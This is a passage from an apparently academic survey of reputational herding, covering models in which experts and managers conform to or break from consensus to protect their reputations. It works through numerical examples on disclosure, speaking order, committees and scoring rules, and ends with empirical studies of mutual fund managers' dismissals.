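The two forces also take different amounts of evidence to overcome. Once the market expects B to copy A, B will dissent only if he is about 92% sure that A is wrong, if able managers never disagree. If errors are independent, he will dissent when he is 65% sure.

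In the two-signal model with independent errors, an expert who gives the expected answer privately thinks it is probably correct, even though she conceals a piece of contrary evidence. By contrast, an expert who is afraid of disagreeing with respected colleagues may think, or even know, that the crowd is wrong. An anonymous poll of opinions could reveal his disagreement, but it would not reveal her contrary evidence unless it also asked what she had seen or how likely she thought each answer was. The engineer with the dam would answer that it will probably hold, and would give her 17% estimate only if the poll asked for a probability.

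This contrast is not perfectly sharp, since in the example with empty signals B invests even though he thinks the project is 53% likely to be bad. Still, he thinks good and bad are almost equally likely, whereas under shared errors B may hide conclusive evidence.

### Finer evidence and vaguer reports

The models so far give an expert only two or three possible signals, but real evidence comes in degrees. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, let signals take any value and found that complete honesty is then almost never stable, even with only one expert.

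Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2% and a forecaster's private data point to 4%. If the two sources are equally reliable, her best estimate is 3%. The evaluator will judge her data by how close they come to actual growth, so if he believes she reports them exactly, she will claim they show 3%. If he expects this, he will double her report's distance from 2% to recover the 4%. She would then say 2.5% so that he infers 3%, and he would have to correct for that too. However many times he corrects, her report will never reveal exactly what she saw.

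Ottaviani and Sørensen find the same pull towards the expected value whenever the prior belief and the errors in the signal are symmetric and single-peaked. Experts avoid extreme predictions because these look like they are based on bad data.

In the version with normally distributed signals, the forecaster can still credibly make a cruder report, saying only whether her data are above or below 2%. If they are above, she expects growth to be above 2% as well, so she has no reason to say otherwise. The evaluator knows how much information a report of "above" carries, so it does not mislead him, but he cannot tell a forecaster who saw 2.1% from one who saw 6%. One could therefore test the theory by checking whether forecasters' private data would improve on their published forecasts, though Ottaviani and Sørensen acknowledge that researchers rarely have access to those data.

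They identify two special cases in which an expert can be fully honest. In the first, her signal is either exactly right or pure noise, so any other number is certain to miss and she reports her signal. In the second, nobody has any prior belief about the answer, so she has no expected value to adjust her report towards.

Competition does not necessarily make experts more willing to contradict the prevailing belief. When experts' signals are independent, nothing an expert says can change what the evaluator expects to think of her rivals, so even if she cares about being thought better than them, she reports as she would if she were alone. This result does not cover contests in which the expert with the highest reputation takes the whole prize.

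Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Professional advice*, model an expert whose signal points towards one of two answers with varying strength. Her ability is the probability that the signal comes from an informative source and not from noise. They prove that she can convey at most two messages, so she can indicate which way her evidence points but not how strongly.

She can also say something informative only over a much narrower range of prior beliefs. With two possible states and an expected ability of ½, that range is about 49.3% to 50.7%. An expert with the same expected ability but only two possible signals could be honest at any prior from 25% to 75%. Even an expert with an excellent reputation cannot be credible here if the prior is below one third or above two thirds.

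The range is so narrow because many experts have weak evidence and are tempted to say whatever people already expect. Only a greater risk in giving the expected answer can deter them. At a prior of 50.5% in favour of the high state, for instance, one stable pattern is that experts say "high" only if they have fairly strong evidence for it. The market then treats "high" as a bold claim, and an expert's reputation suffers heavily if it is wrong. An expert who thinks the high state 58% likely prefers to say "low", a vaguer claim that hurts her reputation less if it is wrong. This deterrent is weak and stops working once the prior passes 50.7%.

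The same model gives a counterexample to the original claim about correlated errors. Two experts speak in turn, with independent signals and an even prior. The first reports the direction of her evidence, which moves the belief to 62.5% one way or the other. That is far outside the range in which the second expert can be credible, so he repeats her answer. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that this meets even the strict definition of herding in Scharfstein and Stein's reply, under which "2 always ignores his own information and follows agent 1".

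When many experts speak in turn, only a finite number say anything informative, provided that each informative report conveys at least some minimum amount of information. Each report moves the prevailing belief further from the middle until nobody can speak credibly, and learning stops while the answer is still in doubt. Even if the experts also care about the decisions people make on their advice, each still conveys at most two distinct messages as long as they care enough about reputation.

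This result depends partly on the form of the signals. In one variant by Ottaviani and Sørensen, unable experts receive extreme signals more often, and a third, middling message becomes credible. Experts fall completely silent only if no signal is strong enough to overturn a firm belief. Normally distributed signals have no such limit, so the forecaster can always say whether her data are above or below what people expect, however sure people are of their expectations.

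## When confident experts break ranks

In the models so far, experts know no more about their own ability than the evaluator does, which is often unrealistic. A forecaster may know that her last success was a fluke, and an engineer knows how carefully she inspected the dam. An expert with good private reasons to think she is able has less to fear from disagreeing. If the evaluator understands this, he will treat her disagreement as a sign of confidence, and it may even raise her reputation. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, therefore use one category, "reputational herding and dispersion", for both conformity and dissent.

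### Experts who know how good they are

Ottaviani and Sørensen trace the idea to Brett Trueman's *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior* (1994), although that paper is mainly about caution. Trueman showed that stock analysts tend to publish forecasts closer to prior expectations, and to other analysts' forecasts, than their information justifies. Ottaviani and Sørensen consider the extreme case where each expert knows for certain whether she is able. Able experts can then report their signals honestly however strong the prevailing belief is, while unable ones sometimes misreport theirs.

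In the dam example, everyone gives the dam a 10% chance of failing, with θ = ½ and *p* = 0.8. An engineer who was unsure of her ability could not credibly warn anyone. But if engineers know their ability, an able one whose signal points to failure puts the chance at 31% and warns. An unable one knows her signal is worthless, so she still puts the chance at 10% and gives whichever answer will make her look better.

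If only able engineers warned, a warning would prove ability even if the dam held, so every unable engineer would want to warn too. But if unable engineers warned whenever their signals pointed to failure, a false alarm would look so bad that they would do better to call the dam safe. They do equally well by warning or calling the dam safe when they warn about 24% of the time, close to the 26% for able engineers. A warning then leaves an engineer with a reputation of 0.77 if the dam fails and 0.45 if it holds, so a false alarm lowers her reputation by only five points.

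The public learns only a little from these warnings. A warning raises the public's estimate of the chance of failure from 10% to 21%, and nearly half of all warnings come from unable engineers, who know nothing about the dam. About half of the unable engineers with alarming signals say the dam is safe, which is the pull towards the expected answer that Trueman described.

Because able experts stay honest, every report adds some information. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that no herd can form in this case if errors are independent, and that a long enough line of experts will find the truth. The same people investing their own money would not always find it, because they could fall into an information cascade.

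### How confident a dissenter must be

In *Herding over the career*, Avery and Chevalier (1999) model managers who may have private information about their own ability. Managers with none herd, while those with enough "anti-herd", meaning they contradict others more often than their evidence warrants. Ottaviani and Sørensen work out where herding gives way to anti-herding.

Managers A and B again face good and bad projects with equal probability, and able managers always see the same signal as each other. Each manager now also receives a private hint about their own ability. A promising manager is able with probability *u*, which is higher than θ, and an unpromising one with a probability lower than θ.

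Suppose that a promising B gets a signal that contradicts A's. If he is able, this can happen only when A is unable, which has probability 1 − θ, and then it happens half the time. If he is unable, it happens half the time whatever A's ability. His chance of being able therefore falls from *u* to

*u*(1 − θ) / [*u*(1 − θ) + (1 − *u*)] = *u*(1 − θ) / (1 − θ*u*).

This is the reputation he can expect from dissent if the market correctly infers that he is promising. If everyone in his position copies A, copying leaves him at θ. Dissent is therefore worthwhile only if the expression above exceeds θ, which rearranges to

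*u* > θ / [1 − θ(1 − θ)].

At θ = ½, the threshold is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. If promising managers have less than a 67% chance of being able, everybody herds.

With independent errors and *p* = 0.8, the threshold is only 0.55. An able B then contradicts A 41% of the time instead of 25%, so a conflict is weaker evidence against him. It is still slightly bad news, because unable managers contradict her 50% of the time. The general formula is

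θ / [1 − θ(1 − θ)(1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*))].

Sharing the blame raises the threshold for speaking up from 0.55 to 0.67. A manager who gives himself a 60% chance of being able would speak up if errors were independent, but he stays silent if able people are misled together. The gap between the thresholds is wider where able people err more often. At *p* = 0.6 they are 0.51 and 0.67, and at *p* = 0.95 they are 0.63 and 0.67. If able managers never erred, they would have no mistakes to share and the thresholds would be equal.

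With independent errors and an even prior, a B who knew nothing about his own ability was indifferent between copying A and dissenting. Once managers know a little about their ability, unpromising ones with contrary signals think A is probably right, so they copy her. A copied mistake then looks less damning, so promising managers start to copy too unless they are confident enough.

### Imitating the confident

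Above the threshold, dissent also becomes attractive to the wrong people. Suppose that able managers always see the same signal, and that half of all managers are promising, with an 80% chance of being able, while the rest have a 20% chance. A has invested, and 1,000 managers are each in B's position. Of the 500 promising managers, 150 get a contrary signal, think the project is 65% likely to be bad, and decline. Of the 500 unpromising managers, 225 get a contrary signal but still think the project is 60% likely to be good.

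If no unpromising manager ever dissented, the market would admire dissenters so much that every unpromising manager would want to dissent. In the stable pattern, about 15% of the 225 (34 managers) contradict A even though they believe she is right. The table shows the resulting reputations.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with A | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Contradicts A | 0.75 | 0.29 |

Being wrong alone is still worse than being wrong with A, so the weak version of Keynes's claim holds. The strong version fails because being right alone now earns the best reputation. Even before anyone knows the outcome, dissent raises a manager's reputation from 0.50 to 0.56. When managers knew nothing about their own ability, dissent lowered it to 0.33.

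Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that neither herding nor signalling is efficient. Herding wastes the evidence of confident managers, and signalling leads some weak managers to contradict a sound decision. The two losses can differ in size. If a good project earns 10 million and a bad one loses 10 million, each of the 34 imitators forgoes an expected gain of 2 million, or about 68 million in all. The 150 confident dissenters each avoid an expected loss of 3 million, or 450 million in all. With these numbers, employers are much better off with signalling than with herding.

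### Contradiction for its own sake

Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, finds a similar excess among decision makers who can take advice. To look able, they contradict the prior belief and their advisers' recommendations too often. Some refuse to consult anybody even when advice is free, presumably because people might credit the adviser with a good decision. Even advisers who care only about the outcome become unreliable, because they expect this behaviour and distort their recommendations.

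Levy (2000), in *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns*, obtained such results without assuming that decision makers and advisers compete for pay or a job. Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, do assume something like rivalry, in that an expert is most valuable when he is the only able one. The second expert to speak always opposes the first if this advantage is large enough, but may herd if it is smaller.

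The earlier example with A and B, in which neither knows anything about their own ability, shows why. When their signals agree, there is a 40% chance that both are able and a 20% chance that only B is. When their signals conflict, there is no chance that both are able and a 33% chance that only B is. Suppose that B gains nothing from being able if A is able too. He would then oppose her every time, even when their signals agreed, to make it seem that they conflicted. This would waste his evidence as completely as copying her would. He would copy her instead if being able alongside an able A were worth more than a third as much to him as being the only able one.

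An expert may also dissent to damage a rival. In *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* (2025), Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez study two experts with different reputations who speak at the same time, so neither has an earlier opinion to copy or contradict. Suppose the public gives the stronger expert a 90% chance of being able and the weaker one 30%. Able experts are always right, and the others are right 60% of the time. If the public assumes both experts report honestly and never learns the truth, agreement would raise the stronger expert's figure to 92% and the weaker one's to 41%, while disagreement would lower them to 85% and 4%.

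Disagreement lowers the stronger expert's reputation by five points but ruins her rival's. If she knows she lacks ability and cares about her lead over him, she may contradict her own signal in the hope of contradicting him. The tactic works best when the audience is unlikely to find out who was right. Levy's decision makers exaggerate evidence they really have, whereas this expert reverses hers. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez find that honest reporting is always possible when the experts have similar reputations.

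### Bold beginners and rigid veterans

Avery and Chevalier's result suggests that managers should grow bolder over their careers, herding at first because they know little about their own ability and dissenting more as they learn about it. This holds only if they learn about their ability faster than their employers do. The threshold depends on how a manager's private confidence compares with their public reputation, so a manager whose record has made employers equally confident has no extra private confidence to signal.

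Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, predict almost the reverse. A manager adjusts an investment as information arrives and wants to look like a fast learner. Suppose the usual investment is 100 million and new data suggest 200 million. A manager with accurate data might go to 180, while one with poor data should stop at 140. The board cannot see the data, so it takes a large move as a sign of accuracy. Managers therefore exaggerate what they have learned.

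Later, the same wish makes them too conservative. A fast learner should have got the investment roughly right by then, so a large change would suggest that their earlier information was poor. So they keep the investment near its old level even when new evidence justifies changing it. Prendergast and Stole derive both results purely from what decisions reveal about competence, without assuming that the rewards for reputation encourage or discourage gambling.

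The two accounts disagree about beginners because they start from different assumptions. In Avery and Chevalier's model, the beginner has a predecessor to follow and does not know his own ability. In Prendergast and Stole's, the manager has no predecessor and is trying to show that his information is accurate. The accounts conflict less over veterans than they seem to, because a manager who sticks to his old position may be sticking to an eccentric one. He would look bold if judged by his distance from the consensus, but timid if judged by how much he revised his forecasts.

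A good public reputation, unlike private confidence, can make dissent harder. Suppose that able managers always see the same signal and the market gives A a 50% chance of being able. By the same reasoning as before, B needs a private confidence of 0.33 to dissent if B's reputation is 0.2, but 0.89 if it is 0.8. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts instead that people with high reputations herd less, because reputation strengthens their trust in their own signals and helps protect them from a bad outcome.

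The cushion appears even when B has no private information about himself. He would lose about 8 points by disagreeing with A if his reputation were 0.9, 17 if it were 0.5 and 5 if it were 0.1. If managers also had some stake in the project's returns, those with middling reputations would be the hardest to persuade to dissent.

### Why middling managers play safe

Zwiebel (1995), in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In his model, managers know more about their own ability than the market does. They choose between the industry's standard project and an unusual one that gives them better odds of reaching any given level of performance. Most may still refuse the better project. If everyone in an industry builds the same kind of factory, employers can compare managers' results to remove the effects of shared luck, but they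 have no such benchmark for a manager who builds something else.

Suppose employers dismiss anyone whose measured performance is below 50. On the standard project, the measurement is at most 5 points too high or too low. The unusual project adds 3 points to performance, but the measurement may be up to 20 points too high or too low, with every error in that range equally likely.

A manager whose true level is 60 is safe on the standard project but has an 18% chance of dismissal on the unusual one. A manager at 40 is certain to lose his job on the standard project but has a 33% chance of keeping it on the unusual one. A manager at 80 is safe either way, so he may as well choose the unusual project for its extra 3 points. The best and worst managers therefore choose the unusual project, and those in between herd on the standard one.

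This result depends on the cut-off, because without a sudden drop in pay or the threat of dismissal at low performance, the manager at 40 would have no such reason to gamble. This is also where Zwiebel disagrees most with the signalling models. In those models, an unpromising manager is indifferent between copying and pretending to be confident, and mostly copies, whereas Zwiebel's worst managers prefer the unusual project. An employer in Zwiebel's industry would be wrong to take unconventional choices as a sign of talent, because the best and worst managers both make them.

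Dasgupta and Sarafidis (2005), in *Managers as Administrators*, trace some of these differences to how the models define ability. The expert models define it as knowing more, while Zwiebel's model and their own define it as being better at carrying things out. This difference can reverse the effect of self-knowledge.

Their example is a university dean who knows what the college needs. Suppose it needs a difficult reorganisation, at which an able dean succeeds 80% of the time and a weak one 40%. If both kinds are equally common and the board expects every dean to do what the college needs, success would raise a dean's reputation (the probability that he is able) from 0.50 to 0.67, and failure would lower it to 0.25. An able dean who reorganised would expect a reputation of 0.58 and a weak one 0.42, while carrying on as usual would leave either at 0.50. The weak dean therefore leaves the problem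 alone. A dean who did not know his own ability would expect 0.50 either way, so he could do what the college needs.

Dasgupta and Sarafidis find that, unless deans randomise, the only stable pattern is for all of them to take the same action whatever the college needs. By contrast, Chen's *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking* finds that a manager who privately knows her ability always invests too much in risky projects, whereas Holmström's manager, who is unsure of her ability, invests too little. If others can verify a project's quality, the unsure manager reveals it and chooses well, but the manager who knows her ability still takes too many risks.

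## What the evaluator sees, and how order, secrecy and scoring change what experts say

In most of the models so far, the evaluator hears what an expert says and later learns the truth. Real evaluators often don't hear what the expert said, or never learn whether she was right. They may also suspect her of a hidden motive, or have the ability to inspect her evidence. Each of these differences changes what an expert gains by saying what she thinks.

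### When nobody learns who was right

Some questions never get an answer. If engineers reinforce a dam after a warning, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. Other questions get an answer only after the expert has retired, or through a disaster that would leave nobody alive to judge her.

Suppose people give a project a 60% chance of being good, and an expert's private signal is bad (θ = ½ and *p* = 0.8, as before). If the evaluator will learn the truth, an honest "bad" gives her an expected reputation of 0.47 and a false "good" gives her 0.43, so she is honest. If he will never learn it, he can judge her only by whether able experts would give her answer more often than unable ones. Able experts get a good signal on such projects 56% of the time and unable ones 50%, so "good" now gives her 0.53, while "bad" still gives her 0.47. She says "good" because, without an outcome, nobody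 can catch the lie. She can be honest at any prior from 35% to 65% if the evaluator sees outcomes, but only at exactly 50% if he doesn't.

An expert who dissents loses reputation at first, even if he is right. In the Scharfstein–Stein example, contradicting A lowers B's reputation from 0.50 to 0.33, and being proved right then raises it to 0.53. If the proof never comes, it stays at 0.33. B would dissent if he was at least 92% sure that A was wrong and knew the truth would come out, but no degree of certainty is enough if it never will. Even if he is certain that A is wrong, dissent is worthwhile for him only if there is at least an 83% chance that the truth will come out while it can still help him.

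Delay has the same effect, because the expert lives with her interim reputation until the answer arrives. Suppose the expert with the bad signal has thirty working years left and values her reputation equally in each. She will be honest only if the answer comes within about eleven years. Oprea's student thesis, *How will they fare on “Judgment Day”?*, contrasts a doctor whose unusual treatment is soon vindicated by tests with a central banker whose unusual policy takes years to assess, while the economy changes around it. The contrast is helpful, but Oprea's model doesn't support it. In the model, giving more weight to the future makes herding more attractive, partly because the second banker follows a better-informed first one.

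### When seeing the decision makes it worse

The usual case for transparency is that people behave better when others can see what they do. Bengt Holmström gave this argument a formal basis in 1979, when he showed that an employer trying to get effort out of a worker never loses by having more information about the worker. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, found an exception for experts. Seeing the results of an expert's decisions helps an employer, but seeing the decisions themselves can do harm.

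In his example, the two states are equally likely and half the experts are able. Able experts always recognise one state but can only guess at the other. If the experts were fund managers deciding whether to buy a share, the able ones would spot every share that was about to rise but would be right only half the time about shares that were about to fall. Unable managers would be right half the time in both cases. The table follows 800 managers who act on their signals.

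| | Bought, and it rose | Bought, and it fell | Passed, and it rose | Passed, and it fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All managers | 300 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Able managers | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Reputation | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Whatever the share does, a manager who bought it looks at least as good as one who didn't. So if clients can see the trades, every manager buys, including those whose signals suggest the price will fall. The managers are right half the time, and clients learn nothing about which of them are skilled.

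If clients instead see only whether the decision turned out well, a good result gives a manager a reputation of 0.60 and a bad one 0.33 (Prat prints two fifths for the second figure, apparently a mistake). The manager's only aim is then to be right, so he follows his signal and succeeds five times in eight. The clients get better decisions and also learn something about his ability.

The result depends on one decision being a much better sign of ability than the other. If able managers also recognised at least 75% of falling shares, managers would still act honestly when watched, and clients would do better to watch the trades. In the symmetric examples used earlier, hiding the statement makes no difference, because the evaluator gives the same credit for either answer if it proves right. Secrecy would not make the dam engineer speak up, because the expected answer would still be more likely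 to prove right.

Prat cites a 1992 comparison by Josef Lakonishok and colleagues in which American pension funds earned less on their shares than mutual funds did, although professional investors watched the pension funds more closely. That fits his argument, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

Prat also finds that the less likely the evaluator is to see the results of a decision, the less of the decision itself it is safe to show him. He writes, "Conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure." The risk of conformism is high in a health system reform, because its provisions are public at once and its effects take years to appear.

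### When being right still looks bad

So far the evaluator has doubted only the expert's ability. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) considers an adviser whose competence nobody questions but who may be biased. A good adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a biased one always pushes the decision in the same direction.

One of his examples is a foreign policy analyst during the Cold War who concludes that the United States should improve relations with Cuba but doesn't want people to think she is soft on communism. Suppose there are 100 impartial analysts, whose information is right 80% of the time, and 100 sympathisers who recommend better relations whatever they find. If better relations are wise, 80 impartial analysts and all 100 sympathisers recommend them. An analyst who gave this advice and proved right is impartial with probability 80/180, or 0.44, down from 0.50. If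 she proves wrong, the figure is 0.17. If she had advised against better relations, everyone would know she was impartial.

The expert's reputation falls when she says what she believes, even if events prove her right. Morris shows that this happens in every equilibrium in which her advice carries any information. It holds even when nobody speaks before her and the two states are equally likely, although an expert who cared only about her reputation for ability would be honest under those conditions.

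The two kinds of reputation are also vulnerable to different statements. An expert hurts her reputation for ability when she contradicts what people expect, and her reputation for good faith when she says what an interested party would say, even if everybody already believes it. A consultant paid by a drug company who calls its widely trusted drug safe takes little risk with his reputation for ability and some with his reputation for good faith. If he calls it dangerous, the risks are reversed.

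The good adviser in Morris's model may care only about good decisions, and protect her reputation so that people will listen to her next time. If later decisions matter enough, good advisers start avoiding the recommendation that makes them look biased. Making it then looks even worse, so biased advisers avoid it too, and the advice conveys no information. But the good adviser can tell the truth if the present decision matters more to the decision maker than the later one.

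When an evaluator watches for bias, biased advisers moderate their advice, and he may learn who they are. Morris finds that these gains can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice.

Morris's result holds only if the suspected bias runs in a single, known direction. If advisers might be biased either way and there are only two possible signals, honesty is possible again. Pavesi and Scotti's *Good Lies* (2017) finds that an expert whose skill and integrity are both in doubt may report truthfully if she cares enough about both. Chen and Ishida (2015) describe the reverse of Morris's case, in which unbiased experts deliberately take the offensive position for the sake of their reputations, so bluntness does not prove honesty.

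### Evidence that others can check

An expert who can show her evidence can use it to answer a suspicious evaluator. Morris agrees that concern for reputation could keep advisers honest if they could later prove what they had seen. But his model is about "soft" information, such as an expert's tacit judgement, which she cannot show to the evaluator.

A manager's reputation for ability depends on what the evaluator can check. Suppose B can prove that his signal contradicted A's but not how good it was. The proof doesn't help him, because a contrary signal is itself evidence against his ability and leaves his reputation at 0.33. He will still reveal it if everybody knows he has a signal, since managers who agree with A will reveal theirs and his silence would show that he disagrees. But if half of all managers in his position have no signal to show, silence leaves his reputation at about 0.45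 before the outcome is known, so he keeps quiet.

Evidence helps B much more if the evaluator can judge its quality. If B hands over drilling results that any geologist can read, the board can assess his work directly instead of inferring his ability from whether he agreed with A. The results may also convince A, in which case B is no longer a dissenter. A public that cannot read the results will probably ask what other experts think, and so go back to judging B by whether he agrees with them.

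People may also wonder why someone went looking for a piece of checkable evidence. Orzach (2025), in *Self-Censorship of Hard Information*, changes Morris's problem by assuming that advisers can hide facts but cannot invent them. Suppose half of all advisers are impartial, and that 20% of the impartial advisers and 60% of the biased ones have found a certain fact. If everyone who has the fact publishes it, an adviser who publishes has a 25% chance of being impartial, and one who stays silent has a 67% chance. If advisers care enough about their reputations, all those who have the fact suppress it, although nobody disputes that it is true. Orzach's real-world example is the economist Roland Fryer, who had data showing no racial disparities in police use of high-level force and alleges that Harvard faculty told him publishing it would ruin his career.

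If impartial researchers were more likely than biased ones to have found the fact, silence would look suspicious and the fact would come out. Otherwise, Orzach proposes that researchers commit before they see the data, for example by registering a plan that lists the results they will publish. Publishing then reveals nothing about a researcher's motives, although refusing to commit does. Someone with access to the data, such as a journal or sponsor, has to enforce the commitment, and it cannot cover unplanned discoveries. If researchers care little about their reputations, commitment can backfire, because it lets biased ones choose in advance what to leave out.

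In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen develops Onora O'Neill's argument that transparency leads people to conceal their actual reasons and invent others for the public. For example, an engineer required to explain why she distrusts a dam may have to cite a measurement that hardly influenced her, when her actual reason is thirty years' experience.

### Who should speak first

Many committees have members speak in order of increasing expertise, so that senior members don't intimidate the others. The models give this custom some support. With an even prior and independent errors, B could not be honest after a highly regarded A spoke first. If a junior member with a reputation of 0.5 speaks first, the prevailing belief moves only to 65%, and a senior member with a reputation of 0.9 can still be honest.

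With a third speaker, the custom can keep the most expert member from reporting what he has seen. Suppose three members have signals that are right 65%, 70% and 75% of the time, and they speak in that order. The first two agree 56% of the time, and when they do, the probability that they are right is 81%. The third then repeats their view whatever his own signal. If his signal contradicted theirs, reporting it would have lowered that probability to 59%, and a chair who wanted to be 70% sure before acting would not have acted.

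Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, conclude that a well-chosen speaking order can draw out more information but not all of it, and that letting the least expert speak first is not always best. They also find that replacing members with abler ones may make a committee herd more and reach worse decisions, which makes sense if each early opinion then shifts the prevailing belief further.

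A thesis on two experts, *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, finds that it is generally better for the more expert one to speak first, and that letting the experts decide when to speak is better than any fixed order. A chair can't safely rely on either rule without knowing the committee, and ordering the speakers by ability requires already knowing who is more able.

### Sealed, delayed and anonymous opinions

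A chair can avoid choosing who speaks first by having everyone write down an opinion before hearing anyone else's. In the Scharfstein–Stein example, B then doesn't know what A has said, but his own signal is the best guide to hers, since their signals agree 62.5% of the time. An honest report gives him an expected reputation of 0.50 and a false one 0.36, so he reports honestly even though able managers make the same mistakes. However, sealed opinions don't offset the effect of a strong prior belief, and the dam engineer would still write "safe". Members also can't use one another's evidence until they have written down their opinions.

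Another option is to keep opinions secret until the outcome is known. In the example with the 60% prior, the expert lied because saying "good" improved her reputation while everyone waited. If nobody sees her answer until the truth is out, she gains nothing in the meantime and is honest again. Prat notes that Sweden, which has one of the strongest freedom of information laws, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government has implemented it. The drawback is that the public must wait, perhaps for years, to find out who advised what. Evaluators will also be tempted to look early, because once the expert has spoken, they always learn more by looking.

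If experts stay anonymous permanently, what they say can't affect their reputations. An expert who cares even slightly about the decision then has a reason to be honest. But she gets no credit for being right, so she has less reason to work hard on the question, and nobody can learn whose advice to trust. Morris's biased advisers also no longer have to moderate their advice to look impartial.

### Committees that speak with one voice

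Bauke Visser and Otto Swank (2007) show in *On Committees of Experts* that when a committee argues in private and publishes only its decision, members who care about their reputations will present a united front. If able people tend to see the same thing, a public split is evidence that some member is not able. With the numbers used for A and B, each member's reputation would rise to 0.60 if the evaluator knew they had agreed and fall to 0.33 if the evaluator knew they had split, so both want to keep a split private.

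Visser and Swank also find that concern for reputation makes the unconventional decision more attractive, the opposite of what Keynes would predict. Suppose a project is worth approving only if both committee members' signals favour it, and outsiders see the decision but never the result. Approval suggests that the members agreed, which gives each of them a reputation of 0.60. Rejection may mean that they disagreed, so it gives them only 0.45. A divided committee is therefore tempted to approve a project it should reject.

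When a committee meets in private, its members can disagree with each other without losing face outside. But the public cannot tell whether the committee was unanimous or evenly divided, and may count a single negotiated statement as several independent opinions.

### Keeping score

The most direct remedy is to reward accuracy. Morris points out that a decision maker who could commit to paying advisers for being right would generally do so, and that his model best fits public debate, where nobody has such a contract.

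A good scoring rule also rewards experts for stating how confident they really are. The Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s, penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The dam engineer believes that the chance of failure is 17%. Although the dam will probably hold, her average penalty is lowest, at 0.141, if she reports that belief. It rises to 0.146 if she repeats the public's 10% and to 0.170 if she says that failure is impossible.

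A single score is mostly luck, so an evaluator needs many of them. Suppose able experts are right 80% of the time and unable ones 50%. If an evaluator thinks an expert has a 0.50 probability of being able, eight right answers out of ten raise it to 0.87. If able experts are right only 60% of the time, six right answers out of ten raise it to just 0.55, and it takes sixty out of a hundred to reach 0.88. In a field where even able people are often wrong, a useful record may take most of a career to build. Keynes's stronger claim is most likely to hold in such a field.

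Scoring can also create distortions. Forecasters who can choose their questions can pick easy ones, and a prize for the single best score encourages extreme forecasts, because a cautious forecaster seldom finishes first. A forecast also can't be scored until the outcome is known, so scoring works well for predictions of tomorrow's rain but offers little to an expert who has one warning to give about an event that may be decades away.

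## What studies of analysts, fund managers, forecasters and scientists have found

Reputational herding is hard to prove because only the expert sees her private signal, and two fund managers who sell the same share may have read the same newspaper. Most early studies measured what Hirshleifer and Teoh call clustering, which includes such parallel responses. They count behaviour as herding only if it comes from people's influence on one another.

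### Funds on the same side of the market

In 1992, Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny devised a widely used measure of clustering in fund managers' trades. For each share in each quarter, they took the fraction of managers trading the share who were buyers, compared it with the average fraction across all shares, and subtracted the gap expected by chance. If 100 managers each tossed a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, the larger side would have 54 members on average, so a split of 54 to 46 would count as no clustering.

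Bikhchandani and Sharma report that the measure of herding averaged 2.7 for 341 managers of American pension and endowment money in 1985–89, 2.5 for 274 mutual funds in 1974–84, and 3.4 for nearly all mutual funds in 1975–94. A value of 2.7 means that if 100 managers traded a typical share, about three more of them were on the same side than chance would explain, a split of roughly 57 to 43. If they had all copied the first manager, the split would have been 100 to 0 and the measure about 46.

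This is weak clustering, but even a high figure would not show why managers traded alike. Many mutual funds buy shares that have recently risen, for instance, which puts them on the same side without any copying. A low figure does not rule out copying either. The measure counts managers but not how much each one trades, so it misses cases where a few dozen buyers want far more shares than a similar number of sellers offer. It also cannot show whether the same funds move together from one quarter to the next. Russ Wermers used a different measure, based on changes in each share's weight in a portfolio, and found that clustering rose with the number of funds trading a share, whereas it fell on the older measure.

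Bikhchandani and Sharma doubt that managers can see each other's holdings of a single share soon enough to copy them, and think copying is more likely at the level of an industry or a country. They still find the low figures surprising, because public news alone should have produced more agreement. Wermers found that the shares mutual funds bought together did better over the next six months than the shares they sold together. The trades therefore seem to have reflected real information, whatever led the managers to make them together.

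### What an unusual portfolio costs a young manager

It is more promising to look at what employers punish. Chevalier and Ellison, in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 people who each ran an American growth or growth-and-income fund alone at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They counted a manager as dismissed if he lost the fund and then either disappeared from the industry's main database or managed less money. This happened in 15.5% of cases each year. Some of these people surely left by choice, but those who disappeared had trailed similar funds by an average of 2.5 percentage points in their last year, so many of them were probably forced out.

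Employers reacted more strongly to the results of younger managers, as one would expect if they were still learning how good those managers were. If a manager of average age, about 44, did ten points worse than the average manager, his chance of losing his job rose by about 7 points. For a manager ten years younger, it rose by 14 points.

For managers under 45, but not for older ones, the risk of dismissal also rose much more when they trailed the market than it fell when they beat it by the same amount. Chevalier and Ellison estimated that trailing the market by 5 percentage points added about 8.6 points to a young manager's risk, while beating it by 5 reduced the risk by only 1.6. A bet that was equally likely to win or lose 5 points would therefore have raised the risk by 3.5 points. This gives young managers a reason to stay close to the market even if nobody compares their choices with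 their colleagues'.

Chevalier and Ellison then asked whether employers also cared how managers got their results. They measured how far each fund's holdings in ten industries differed from those of similar funds. The average fund was about as unusual as one that held 14 percentage points more than its peers in one industry and 14 points less in another. For a fund one standard deviation more unusual, those gaps would be 22 points. They similarly measured each fund's risk apart from general market movements, and its bets on the direction of the market. The table shows how many percentage points one extra standard deviation on each measure added to the risk of dismissal, beyond the effect of the fund's performance.

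| | Unusual industries | Unusual level of fund-specific risk | Unusual bet on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 35, trailed the market | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Age 35, beat the market | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| Age 45, trailed the market | 2.7 | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| Age 45, beat the market | 0.4 | −2.2 | −1.9 |

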